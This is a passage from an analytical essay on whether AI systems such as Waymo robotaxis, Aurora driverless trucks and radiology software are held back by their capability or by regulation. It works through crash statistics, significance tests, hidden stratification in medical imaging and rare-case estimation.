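The same mileage proves less about deaths. At Kalra and Paddock's rate, human drivers would have about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even a record with no deaths could have been luck, since a driver of ordinary human quality would have a 5 percent chance of achieving it. Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo, two of them within the period. In San Francisco in January 2025, the driver of a Tesla caused a pile-up that struck an empty Waymo and killed a man. In Arizona that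 September, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Data*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The third crash killed a pedestrian in Dallas in August 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reported that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them.

A fatal crash can also involve more vehicles than deaths, as when two cars collide and one person dies. Company reports cover a fleet's own vehicles, so the comparable human figure is the number of vehicles in fatal crashes per mile. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in Waymo's areas. That is about 2.2 per 100 million miles, twice the national death rate. At that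 rate, about six human-driven vehicles would be in fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven.

| Measure | Expected at the human rate | Observed | Chance of so low a count if Waymo were no better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious crashes | 58 | 3 | Below one in a billion billion |
| People killed | 3 | 2 | 43% |
| Vehicles in fatal crashes | 6 | 2 | 6% |

The fatal-crash comparison falls just short of the usual 5 percent threshold. At the IIHS rate, two fatal crashes would meet the threshold at about 286 million miles. If Waymo's next count included the Dallas crash as a third, the required mileage would rise to about 352 million. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low for a significant result.

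Small numbers can mislead in individual cities too. Waymo reports 100 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance in Los Angeles, so Waymo's record of zero is strong evidence that it is safer there. In Atlanta they would have had about two, and a driver only as safe as an ordinary human would have none about 15 percent of the time.

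### An outside check

The IIHS study covers Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, up to the end of 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, while people report only about half of their crashes to the police. The three researchers therefore read the description of every incident involving a self-driving vehicle and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Two of them had to agree, and they counted doubtful cases as reportable.

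That left Waymo with 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a confidence interval from 60 to 75 percent. It was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but it had driven only about 555,000 miles there. The human rate implied two crashes over that distance, and Waymo had two. Even zero crashes would not have shown that its cars were safer.

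The comparison depends heavily on how Teoh and colleagues classified incidents. They excluded 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless incidents as too minor, leaving 64, while human drivers would have had about 203 reportable crashes over the same distance. The difference would disappear only if they had wrongly excluded about 139 of the 308, or 45 percent. When they checked their coding across all companies, federal records mentioned police involvement in 16 percent of the incidents they had judged too minor. That suggests they made some mistakes, but far too few to close the gap.

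### Objections to the record

Waymo chose the method for the comparison, publishes it, and has an obvious interest in the result. Koopman, the safety engineer, argues in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that such dashboards can work as publicity that plays down unusual failures and traffic jams. The crash counts come from federally required reports, but the mileage comes only from Waymo, and the IIHS study had to rely on that mileage too. Waymo also marks a crash as unknown when it cannot get the police report, so the count of three serious crashes could rise, though it would have to reach the mid-forties to be consistent with the human rate.

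The benchmark could also be wrong. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 3.77 per million miles and its own at 0.67, while the IIHS figures are 1.49 and 0.28. Waymo weights the human rate towards the busy streets its cars use and corrects for injury crashes that people do not report. The IIHS researchers used whole urban areas, did not correct for unreported crashes and left out Waymo's most minor incidents. Both methods give a reduction of just over 80 percent, which is reassuring. Their human rates differ most in San Francisco, by a factor of about five (6.71 and 1.27). If Waymo's benchmark for serious crashes were too high by the same factor, people would be expected to have 11 serious crashes over the distance in which Waymo had three. If Waymo were no safer than people, chance would still produce a count that low less than 1 percent of the time.

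Some critics object that the average human driving record includes drunk drivers and old cars. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol was a factor in 41 percent of fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare either with how people actually drive or with how well they could drive. Even if half of the 58 expected serious crashes were left out, the remaining 29 would be far more than three. The objection matters more when the margin is narrower, such as the 35 percent in San Francisco. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers in the same way because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

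Empty cars lower injury counts because they have no occupants to injure. Nearly half of the Waymos in reportable crashes in the IIHS sample were empty. But airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, so empty cars explain only part of the difference in injuries.

The limited operating domain is a more serious objection, because no amount of city driving can answer it. The comparison excludes freeways and covers cities with little snow. In the IIHS sample, 48 percent of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. The record is strong evidence that Waymo has reached the human standard on those streets, but weak evidence about how it would drive in a blizzard or on a rural highway.

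The count also leaves out some crashes to which a Waymo contributes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo that a routing error sent onto a freeway in October 2025, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways and crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo, so it probably does not include this one. The article also reviewed 78 crashes with an injury or a deployed airbag and found that in 48, another vehicle had hit a Waymo from behind.

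### Replies to Kalra and Paddock

One reply is that nobody judges a car's safety by its mileage alone. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, the researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out that developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road. He and his colleagues therefore use Bayesian methods, which start from the confidence that earlier evidence justifies and calculate how much the driving adds.

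As a simplified example, suppose a car's death rate is either a fifth of the human rate or twice the human rate. Each mile without a death is slightly more likely at the lower rate, so the odds shift towards that rate as those miles add up.

| Earlier confidence that the car is the safer kind | Death-free miles needed to reach 95 percent |
|---|---|
| 10% | 262 million |
| 50% | 150 million |
| 90% | 38 million |

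Good simulations and track tests could thus reduce the driving needed by more than 100 million miles, if the investigator trusts them. Strigini warns that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on prior confidence. He also acknowledges that the calculations assume the car and its driving conditions don't change, which is normally false. Waymo's total, for example, combines several generations of software and hardware.

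Strigini points out that Kalra and Paddock asked how a developer could prove a car safe before mass use, and that it is easier to judge whether a fleet already in wide use has proved safe, because the fleet keeps adding miles. Another contributor to the list objected that 100 cars was an arbitrary number. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

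The other reply is to use less severe crashes as stand-ins for deaths. By Kalra and Paddock's own figures, showing a 20 percent improvement with 80 percent power takes 11 billion miles for deaths but only 161 million for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes. Waymo's case relies on this approach, which assumes that whatever prevents injuries also prevents deaths. That is plausible because the same mistakes cause both.

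Waymo's two fatal crashes are a reason for some caution. If its cars had cut fatal crashes by the same 95 percent as serious ones, the expected number would have fallen from six to about 0.3, and the chance of two or more would be 4 percent. Perhaps the crashes that remain are disproportionately those in which another driver is going too fast for any car in the Waymo's position to escape. Two crashes are too few to establish this, but a forecaster should not assume that deaths have fallen by 95 percent.

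### Proving that a system is no worse

A regulator may be willing to accept a system if a test shows that it is no worse than people by more than a set margin. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. Kalra and Paddock mention this option without working it out. By their formula, if a car is really 20 percent safer than human drivers, it would take 11.3 billion miles to prove that it has fewer deaths than they do. Proving that it is less than 20 percent worse would take a quarter of that, about 2.8 billion miles, because the gap the test must detect is twice as wide.

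Cancer screening allows the same choice, and the MASAI trial used a 20 percent margin for interval cancers. The figures here are illustrative and assume two equal groups, a rate of 2 interval cancers per 1,000 women with standard reading, 80 percent power and a 95 percent confidence interval. With *a* cancers in one group and *b* in the other, the standard error of the logarithm of *a*/*b* is about √(1/*a* + 1/*b*).

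| What the trial must show | True performance with AI | Women needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 20% more interval cancers | Same rate as standard reading | 236,000 |
| Less than 20% more interval cancers | 12% fewer | 87,000 |
| Fewer interval cancers | 12% fewer | 513,000 |

In the first row, the margin allows a ratio of up to 1.2, whose logarithm is 0.182. The uncertainty must be 2.8 times smaller, or 0.065, which requires about 472 cancers in each group, or 236,000 women per group (472 ÷ 0.002). A system that reads as well as radiologists would need a trial of more than 470,000 women to pass. A health authority that insisted on proof of superiority could wait indefinitely, because no trial can reliably show that an equally good system is better.

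### What a missing proof means

A lack of proof that a car is safer than human drivers is weak evidence about whether capability or deployment is holding it back. Suppose two cars have each driven a billion miles, one with a true death rate 20 percent below the human rate and the other 20 percent above it. The power calculation gives an 87 percent chance that the better car's record would not prove it safer than human drivers, and a 99 percent chance for the worse car. Learning only that the proof is missing therefore gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.87, which lowers a 50 percent probability that the car is the better one to 47 percent.

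The result is very different for injuries over the same billion miles. People would have about 770 reported injuries and the better car about 616, a difference the test would almost always detect. If a company had driven that far and its injury rate still looked no better than the human one, the car would almost certainly not be 20 percent safer on injuries. A lack of proof is therefore good evidence of a capability limit only when a capable system would very probably have produced the proof by then.

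The investigator also needs data on both crashes and miles. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), companies must report their crashes but not their miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. The researchers counted 41 reportable crashes by the driverless cars of Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, but could not calculate a crash rate without its mileage.

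A burden of proof can by itself hold back a good system. If a regulator admitted only cars with a proven lower death rate, a test fleet of 100 cars that were really 20 percent safer would need centuries to prove it. Those cars would be deployment-limited because they lacked proof. The opposite rule, which admits any car that nobody has proved more dangerous, would let in some bad ones, so who bears the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the human record.

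Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot schemes, along with rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in. Waymo's history roughly followed that course. Its driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, and Waymo could not have gathered a convincing record if officials had demanded one before allowing driverless operation.

Waymo's safety record on serious crashes is now proven for the streets where it operates, so a city with similar streets that still keeps the cars out is more likely to be limited by deployment than by capability. Infobae reports that officials in some of the largest American cities remain reluctant, citing traffic disruption and the loss of driving jobs. A better crash record would not address either concern.

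## Checking for failures in rare cases

A crash rate or an accuracy score combines common and rare cases, so a system can match people overall and still do much worse on the rare ones. If nobody can recognise those cases in advance, the system can't safely work alone. The invented figures below cover 1,000 scans, 50 of them unusual.

| Correct readings | 950 ordinary scans | 50 unusual scans | All 1,000 scans |
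|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 940 | 30 | 970 |
| Radiologist | 920 | 45 | 965 |

The software reads more scans correctly overall, but it misreads 20 unusual scans, against the radiologist's 5. If staff could pick out the unusual scans, they could send those to the radiologist and get 985 readings right. If they can't, a radiologist has to look at all 1,000 scans to find the 50 unusual ones, and the software saves little work. Five extra correct readings might justify using the software alone if every mistake were equally harmful, but serious diseases tend to be rarer than mild ones.

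A capability limit keeps hospitals from leaving the software unsupervised, because it fails on the scans that matter most and gives no warning. An observer who knows only that the software is accurate overall may blame law or habit instead.

Adoption can also stay flat for years while such a system improves. One commenter on the online essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* suggests that a product might win 1 percent of its potential market if it fails 0.1 percent of the time, half if it fails 0.01 percent of the time, and 99 percent if it fails 0.001 percent of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, but if adoption follows a similar pattern, a rise in accuracy from 99.9 to 99.99 percent could set off a rush of buying that looks like a change in attitudes.

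### Measuring performance by case type

Evaluators can check for these failures by listing the types of case in the task, then scoring both the system and people on each type. But test data rarely record the types that matter. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look different, and the largest group dominates the score.

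In one study, researchers tried three ways of finding groups of cases where a model performs poorly. The most direct is for a specialist to list the groups beforehand and label the test cases. A model for detecting hip fractures on X-rays had found 98.1 percent of 643 fractures. After a radiologist sorted the fractures, the results showed that the model had found only 90.0 percent of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1 percent of the 81 across the neck of the thigh bone. Those 81 were 13 percent of the fractures but accounted for about 7 of the model's 12 misses. The study doesn't report radiologists' scores for the same groups, so it shows that the model's performance was uneven but not that it was worse than radiologists'.

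A specialist can also review the model's mistakes to find what they have in common. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this with a public reproduction of CheXNet, the model that had beaten a panel of radiologists at detecting pneumonia. They looked at how well it detected pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around the lung and can collapse it. The model's AUC for this condition was 0.87, but a radiologist who reviewed the missed cases noticed that few of the patients had a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat it. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for untreated patients, whose lives may be at risk. Four-fifths of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly reflected how well the model did on patients who had already been treated.

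The third way is to let a program group the cases by how the model represents them and compare error rates between groups. This worked on the chest X-rays, where 17 percent of cases in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84 percent in the low-error group. It did not separate the groups usefully on a set of limb X-rays.

All three methods can miss failures, and the problem persists in models newer than those of 2019. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that hospitals' records often lack the details needed to define the groups where models fail. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) says that programs for spotting unusual images catch obvious outliers but struggle to detect small differences in how a machine took the image.

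Some case types have hardly any AI products to test. Mousa's article in Works in Progress reports that about 60 percent of radiology models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of American scans, and that few products cover spine, thyroid, or head and neck imaging. One reason is that developers need many labelled examples, which favours common scans. An investigator assessing the whole job of reading scans should count a finding that no product covers as a failure.

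### Estimating what nobody has seen

No list of case types is complete, but an investigator can use the Good-Turing estimate to work out how often a case of an unlisted type will turn up. If a log contains *N* cases, and *N*₁ types appear exactly once, the chance that the next case is of a type not yet seen is about *N*₁/*N*.

Suppose a company's cars log 10,000 unusual events, and engineers sort them into types such as "horse on the road" or "traffic light lying on its side". If 40 types appear exactly once, about 40/10,000 = 0.4 percent of future events will be of types not yet in the log. If we took one event at random out of the log and treated it as the next to arrive, its type would be new only if it were one of the 40 that appear once, which has a 40 in 10,000 chance.

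New types of events can cause most of the failures even if they make up only 0.4 percent of the unusual events a car meets. Suppose the software handles 99.9 percent of familiar types of events but only half of new types. It then fails on familiar types in about 0.1 percent of all unusual events and on new types in 0.2 percent. If a car meets an unusual event every 50 miles, it will meet a new type every 12,500 miles, or about once a year in ordinary driving.

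The estimate assumes that future events will resemble the logged ones, so a log from Phoenix won't show how often new types of events will occur in a Boston winter. It also depends on how finely the engineers sort events, since narrower types produce more that appear only once. The estimate measures how often new types occur, not how much harm they do.

Counting incidents car by car can overstate a company's experience with events that affect many cars at once. Waymo's cars made 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. A log that recorded each stop separately would make it look as if Waymo had a lot of experience with power cuts, although it had observed only one.

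### Why fixing failures one by one may stop working

Developers usually improve a self-driving car by driving it, finding a failure, fixing it and driving again. Whether this works depends on how the remaining failures are distributed. Koopman (2018) illustrates this with two cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles and are each tested for a billion miles. One faces 100 types of surprise and the other 100,000. The last two rows of the table follow from his figures.

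| | 100 types | 100,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of one given type | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Types seen in a billion miles | All, about 10 times each | About 1%, nearly all once |
| Miles between surprises after fixing every type seen | With luck, no surprises remain | 1.01 million |
| Good-Turing share of unseen types before the fixes | About 0% | About 99% |
| Further miles needed to halve the surprise rate | None | About 69 billion |

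Both cars have the same record before the fixes, with about 1,000 surprises each. But the second has a heavy tail, meaning that many very rare types of surprise together account for most of the risk, and a billion miles of testing and repair improves it by only 1 percent. At the 4 million miles a week Waymo was driving in early 2026, 69 billion miles would take more than 300 years. A forecaster can use the Good-Turing estimate to tell the two cars apart before any fixes, which makes it more useful than the surprise rate alone.

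Koopman's example assumes that each fix removes one type of surprise. In practice, a fix might cover many related types, and a better model might handle types it has never encountered. Waymo (2026) agrees that it cannot find every rare case by driving, and also tests such cases in simulation, where an AI critic reviews tens of billions of miles for bad driving. Those miles help only to the extent that the simulated events resemble those that will occur on real roads.

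*What's Hard About Long Tails?* supports Koopman's view with a count. If a car has 100 subsystems and any six can interact to cause a failure, there are about a trillion places where a problem could occur. A commenter replied that this makes the failures numerous but not likely. The reply is fair, because the failures' combined probability is what matters, and it can't be found by counting combinations.

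Waymo's safety record is the best evidence against the most pessimistic view, that rare failures can't be overcome. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng judged self-driving cars significantly less safe than human drivers and blamed the rarity of dangerous events. By mid-2026, Waymo's serious crash rate was far below the human rate on the streets it serves. So the rare situations that cause serious crashes there were few enough to handle, at least with help from remote staff.

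### School buses, a power cut and floods

Koopman (2026) observes in slides on remote assistance that the failures that still embarrass robotaxi companies mostly come from unusual situations. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman defines such situations, or edge cases, as anything that the training data under-represent, however common it is on the street. An edge case may also be a new combination of ordinary things. For example, a car should stop at a stop sign on a fixed pole and then go, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. But if a road worker is holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign round.

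Koopman cites a *Wired* report from March 2026 that a school district tried to help train Waymo's cars to stop for its buses, and that the effort failed. School buses are common, and the law about stopping for them is clear. Koopman suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one large network learns the whole task from examples, because engineers then struggle to work out which new data will correct an error. He says this explanation is speculation. The failure itself is good evidence of a capability limit on this type of case, since no rule or buyer stood in the way and the company had good reason to fix it.

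During the power cut, cars all over San Francisco had trouble at the same time. If every long stop had needed a person, each of Waymo's roughly 70 remote agents would have had to handle about 23. This may overstate the load, since some cars could have recovered unaided, but it shows why average staffing is a poor guide to how a company will cope in emergencies. Koopman wants companies to plan staffing for such surges, and for hurricanes and earthquakes they have not yet faced. The need for more staff counts as a capability limit because the staff would be making up for a weakness in the cars.

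Koopman describes a car trained on dry and wet roads that meets a flooded one, which its training data haven't prepared it to handle. More training on rain would not necessarily help, because a flooded road isn't simply a very wet one. A company can reduce the risk by suspending service when it expects floods, but this narrows its operating domain.

### Who set the limits, and what the system hands back

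Almost every working system has limits on where or on whom it may be used, and who set those limits is evidence about why the domain lags. A developer that stays well inside what the law allows probably doubts its own system, while one that wants to go further and has the evidence but can't get permission is facing a barrier to deployment. Waymo faced both kinds of limit in California in the summer of 2026, when it had paused its own freeway driving and the state controlled where it could operate.

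Philip Koopman told Congress in 2023 that regulations placed no meaningful limits on companies developing driverless technology (*Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*). If he was right, small service areas were largely the companies' own choice then. But he was arguing for stricter rules, and California did require permits to carry passengers. Companies may also choose small areas because dense districts pay best or because they fear lawsuits. An investigator can check whether capability is a reason by finding out how the cars perform when the company tests them outside the service area with a safety driver on board.

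A regulatory limit can reflect a capability limit. According to Mousa, the FDA requires makers of autonomous radiology software to show that the software will refuse scans that are blurry, come from an unusual scanner or lie outside its competence. Software that can't do this has the same weakness as the hypothetical software at the start of this section. If the FDA rejects it, the barrier looks legal, but repealing the rule would not make the software safe to use on its own.

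It also helps to track the share of cases that a system hands back to people. Suppose two products each hand back 30 percent of scans. Two years later, with similar patients and no more errors on the scans they keep, one hands back 12 percent and the other still hands back 30 percent. The first was limited by capability and is catching up. The second may still be unable to read many kinds of rare scans that together make up a large share of the total, or a rule may fix its share, for example by reserving children's scans for doctors. The investigator can find out by running the second product on the scans it hands back, without using its readings in patients' care. If it reads them as well as doctors do, the rule is the limit.

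The condition about errors matters because a system can also hand back fewer cases by guessing. Recent tests of general AI models on hard scans suggest that this is a real danger. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) gave 50 difficult cases to four qualified radiologists, four trainees and five leading models. The radiologists scored 83 percent, the trainees 45 percent and the best model, GPT-5, 30 percent. Two months later, the same team's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reported that Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51 percent on the same cases. This version of the test required models to give one diagnosis without stating any uncertainty, so it could not show whether they would have handed over the cases they got wrong.

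The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test of 16 models on 200 cases, with a confidence rating for each answer. A confident right answer earned full points, a confident wrong one lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the top-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro was the best model and came close to the radiologists. The researchers concluded that several models would have scored much better by declining to answer more often.

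So the gap in accuracy on hard cases has nearly closed in about a year, but the one in recognising doubtful cases is still wide. A small check in *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) is consistent with this. Reviewers judged that a clinician would have abstained on 38 of 49 altered medical questions, and the model abstained on only 5 of those 38. Neither test establishes how commercial radiology products behave on a hospital's ordinary scans, because the RadLE cases were deliberately hard and the models were general-purpose.

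### People fail on rare cases too

Defenders of these systems reply that people also do badly in strange situations. *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* reports that the robotaxi company Cruise made the general point in 2023 in a full-page advertisement headed "Humans are terrible drivers". The radiology tests give the reply some support, since trainees got fewer than half of the hard cases right and the radiologists in the second test earned fewer than half of the available points. If a system fails on 10 percent of a rare type of case and people do too, the system is no worse than they are.

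The reply is a good reason to score people on the same rare cases as the system, and it is strongest where there is a long record. Waymo's crash total already includes the rare events its cars met, so a critic who points to a strange failure must still explain why that total is so much lower than the human one. The reply is much weaker for new cities and new weather, which the total doesn't cover.

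Koopman accepts that human drivers have edge cases, but argues that they usually sense something is wrong and slow down to gain time, whereas machine learning tends to be overconfident in these situations. He offers no figures for the comparison, though the radiology scores are consistent with it. People are also less likely to make the same mistake at the same time. Drivers who reach a dark traffic light each decide for themselves, but every car in a fleet may run the same software, so a weakness that would trouble one driver in a thousand can stop hundreds of cars on the same evening.

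## Looking where the rules are looser

An investigator can test whether rules are holding a system back by looking at places where the rules are looser. If rules are holding it back, the system should spread and perform well in those places, and use should rise after a rule is relaxed. If the system stays rare even where nothing forbids it, the rules elsewhere are probably not the main obstacle.

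### Choosing the comparison

The best comparison is between two places that have different rules but are similar in other things that affect use, such as wages, weather and roads. Comparing one place before and after a rule change can mislead, because the system may have improved over the same months. Economists therefore often use difference-in-differences, which takes the change in use where the rule changed and subtracts the change in use where it did not.

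Suppose software handles 2 percent of prescription renewals in each of two states. State A then stops requiring a doctor to approve each one, and a year later the share is 10 percent in state A and 5 percent in state B. State A gained 8 points, but state B gained 3 without any change in the law, so the estimated effect of dropping the rule is 5 points. This assumes that state A would also have gained 3 points if it had kept the rule, which is more believable if the two states' shares had moved together in earlier years.

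The timing of a rule change can also mislead, because companies lobby hardest when their products are nearly ready. Use may then jump after a change that would have had no effect two years earlier. Rule changes that lawmakers scheduled long in advance are better tests. Land Line's *Self-driving trucks roll back into statehouse fights* describes a 2024 Kentucky law that requires a human on board heavy automated trucks only until July 2026, although a later bill sought to restore a driver requirement.

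Finally, the investigator has to check performance as well as adoption, because a light rule can let in a poor system.

### Driverless trucks in Texas and California

A 2017 Texas law allows vehicles to drive without a human on board, and companies need no separate permits from cities. Even the authorisation the state introduced on 28 May 2026 requires little. According to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles*, vehicles must obey traffic law, comply with federal law, be registered and insured, carry a recording device and be able to reach a safe state after a failure. California, by contrast, barred autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more until 28 April 2026.

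Driverless trucks did not spread in Texas years ago, as they should have if bans like California's had been the main obstacle. By April 2024 the trucks of Aurora, one of the leading developers, had hauled freight over more than 1 million miles of public highway, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that every one had a safety driver. Aurora had planned to remove the drivers by the end of 2024, then postponed this to April 2025, according to ABC News' *Autonomous truck company Aurora delays hauling freight without human drivers until April* (2024), though Texas law did not require the delay. Service between Dallas and Houston began with two trucks. By then, Aurora had completed more than 3 million supervised miles and 1,200 with nobody in the cab, as FreightWaves' *Aurora goes driverless with partners Uber Freight, Hirschbach* reported.

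About two weeks later, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat. In *Updating Our Driverless Operations*, its chief executive, Urmson (2025), wrote that the truck maker Paccar had asked for this because of prototype parts in its vehicles. Transport Topics, in *Aurora Reverses Course, Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat*, inferred from the announcement that the companies disagreed about whether a person was needed.

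This also affects how to read Aurora's mileage. In October 2025 the company announced that it had passed 100,000 driverless miles with five trucks (Land Line, 2025), but most of those miles must have had an observer on board. Quartz (2026) reported the same arrangement on runs for the distributor McLane in May 2026. The observer doesn't drive, so the miles are fair evidence about ordinary driving but weaker evidence about what happens when a part fails and nobody is there.

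Paccar's request is hard to classify. It reflected a capability limit if the prototype parts could have failed dangerously, because the truck as a whole could not yet do the task, but a deployment limit if the parts were sound and Paccar mainly feared lawsuits. Aurora avoided the objection by buying tractors from another maker, International, and paying a contractor to fit Aurora's equipment. By July 2026 Aurora was running trucks with nobody behind the wheel between Midland and a sand mine at Monahans, according to Dallas Innovates' *Aurora Innovation Keeps on Trucking with Autonomous Freight Transport in North Texas*. Paccar still had no plans to take drivers out. This suggests that by then Paccar's caution, rather than the driving software, was keeping people in its cabs. It is weaker evidence about May 2025, because Aurora had released several versions of its software since.

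Weather is a clearer case of limited capability. Aurora (2026) reported that bad weather constrained its driverless operations in Texas about 40 percent of the time in 2025. Its next software release could handle rain, fog and heavy wind, and the company also approved a roughly 1,000-mile route between Fort Worth and Phoenix. A human driver has to stop and rest on a trip that long, so an unattended truck could nearly halve the journey time. But Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* reported that the trucks would at first carry an observer and follow the legal limits on drivers' hours, which removed most of the advantage.

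Even in Texas, driverless trucks faced a federal rule that requires a driver to place warning devices around a stopped truck, which a truck with no one aboard cannot do. Aurora and Waymo asked for a waiver in 2023, Aurora sued over the refusal in early 2025, and the government issued a three-month waiver that October and a five-year exemption a year later (Hayek, 2026, *US Grants Safety Feature Exemption For Self-Driving Trucks*). The rule did not prevent the launch, which came months before the first waiver, but it may have discouraged customers and investors from planning for large fleets.

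In late July 2026, Aurora had 25 trucks operating, only a handful of them the new International ones, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). By comparison, a state senator quoted by Land Line said nearly 80,000 people drive tractor-trailers and buses in New York alone. Aurora now aims to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year, and Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* (2026) links the company's growth forecasts to the federal exemption. Any jump in the number of trucks will be hard to attribute to the exemption, because new hardware and a new assembly line arrived in the same months. Production may also be limiting growth more than regulation for now, since finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026) reports that supply delays and quality checks slowed it.

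California's ban therefore had very little effect before 2025, because there were hardly any driverless trucks. Its effect would have grown from 2026, as trucks that could run unattended began to appear. Lifting the ban should not cause an immediate jump in deployment, because the California DMV requires 500,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before a company can apply to deploy heavy trucks. If each truck drove 500 miles a day, a fleet of 25 would finish both phases in 80 days and a fleet of five in 400. Aurora and its rival Kodiak were among the first to receive test permits, according to *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026), but the Teamsters union has sued over the regulations. If driverless trucks are still absent from California several years after the court case ends, the old ban will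 not be the reason.

Driverless trucking in Texas is better evidence of whether companies trust their trucks than of how safe the trucks are. The 100,000 driverless miles that Aurora had reported by October 2025 are far too few to show anything about fatal crashes. The Truck Safety Coalition, which opposed the federal exemption, complained of a "scarcity of information". Places with light rules often require little reporting, so it can be hardest to find out how well a system works in the places that best show whether it will spread.

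Texas gives robotaxis the same freedom, and Waymo serves Dallas, Houston, Austin and San Antonio. Mass Transit's *What Dallas drivers need to know about autonomous vehicles, where they operate* notes that some of the vehicles still cannot operate in heavy rain. Loosening the rules elsewhere would not remove that limit.

### Tuberculosis screening

In medicine, the reverse happens when software spreads because there are too few people to do the work. Many countries with high rates of tuberculosis have few radiologists, and chest X-rays are a quick way to find people who need a laboratory test. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) advised that screening programmes may use software instead of a human to read the X-rays of people aged 15 and over. It made the recommendation conditional and rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

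In *Tuberculosis detection from chest x-rays for triaging in a high tuberculosis-burden setting*, Qin, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) tested five commercial programs on the stored X-rays of 23,954 people screened in Dhaka. Everyone had also taken a sputum test that detects the bacterium's genetic material, so the researchers could score both the software and Bangladeshi radiologists against its results. All five programs beat the radiologists. Using the programs to decide who needed the sputum test could halve the number of tests and still find at least 90 percent of the cases. The programs did worse on people over 60 and on those who had had tuberculosis before.

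One of the five was qXR, the program that did not change the time to lung cancer diagnosis in England. English staff still reported every X-ray, but the software's job also differed between the two countries. Tuberculosis screening looks for one disease, and a sputum test catches the false alarms. An English chest X-ray report covers every visible abnormality, and a family doctor may send the patient home based on it. The Dhaka result is therefore good evidence that software can do tuberculosis triage, but weak evidence that English rules are keeping a capable system from writing full reports.

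The alert threshold also has to be set locally, as with Epic's sepsis model, because the score needed to find 90 percent of cases varies between programs, software versions and populations.

### X-rays that no doctor reads

European regulators have allowed more automation in reading chest X-rays than American ones have. In 2022 ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received the CE mark that a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. It was the first such approval for software that reports some X-rays with no radiologist involved. ChestLink issues a report only when it is highly confident that an image is normal and leaves every other image to a person.

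Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, estimated how much of radiologists' work this could take over. They ran the software on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals and had specialist radiologists decide which X-rays were abnormal. The software flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images, or 99.1 percent, while the original hospital reports identified 72.3 percent. However, its confidence was high enough to clear only 120 of the 429 normal images, or 7.8 percent of all the images.

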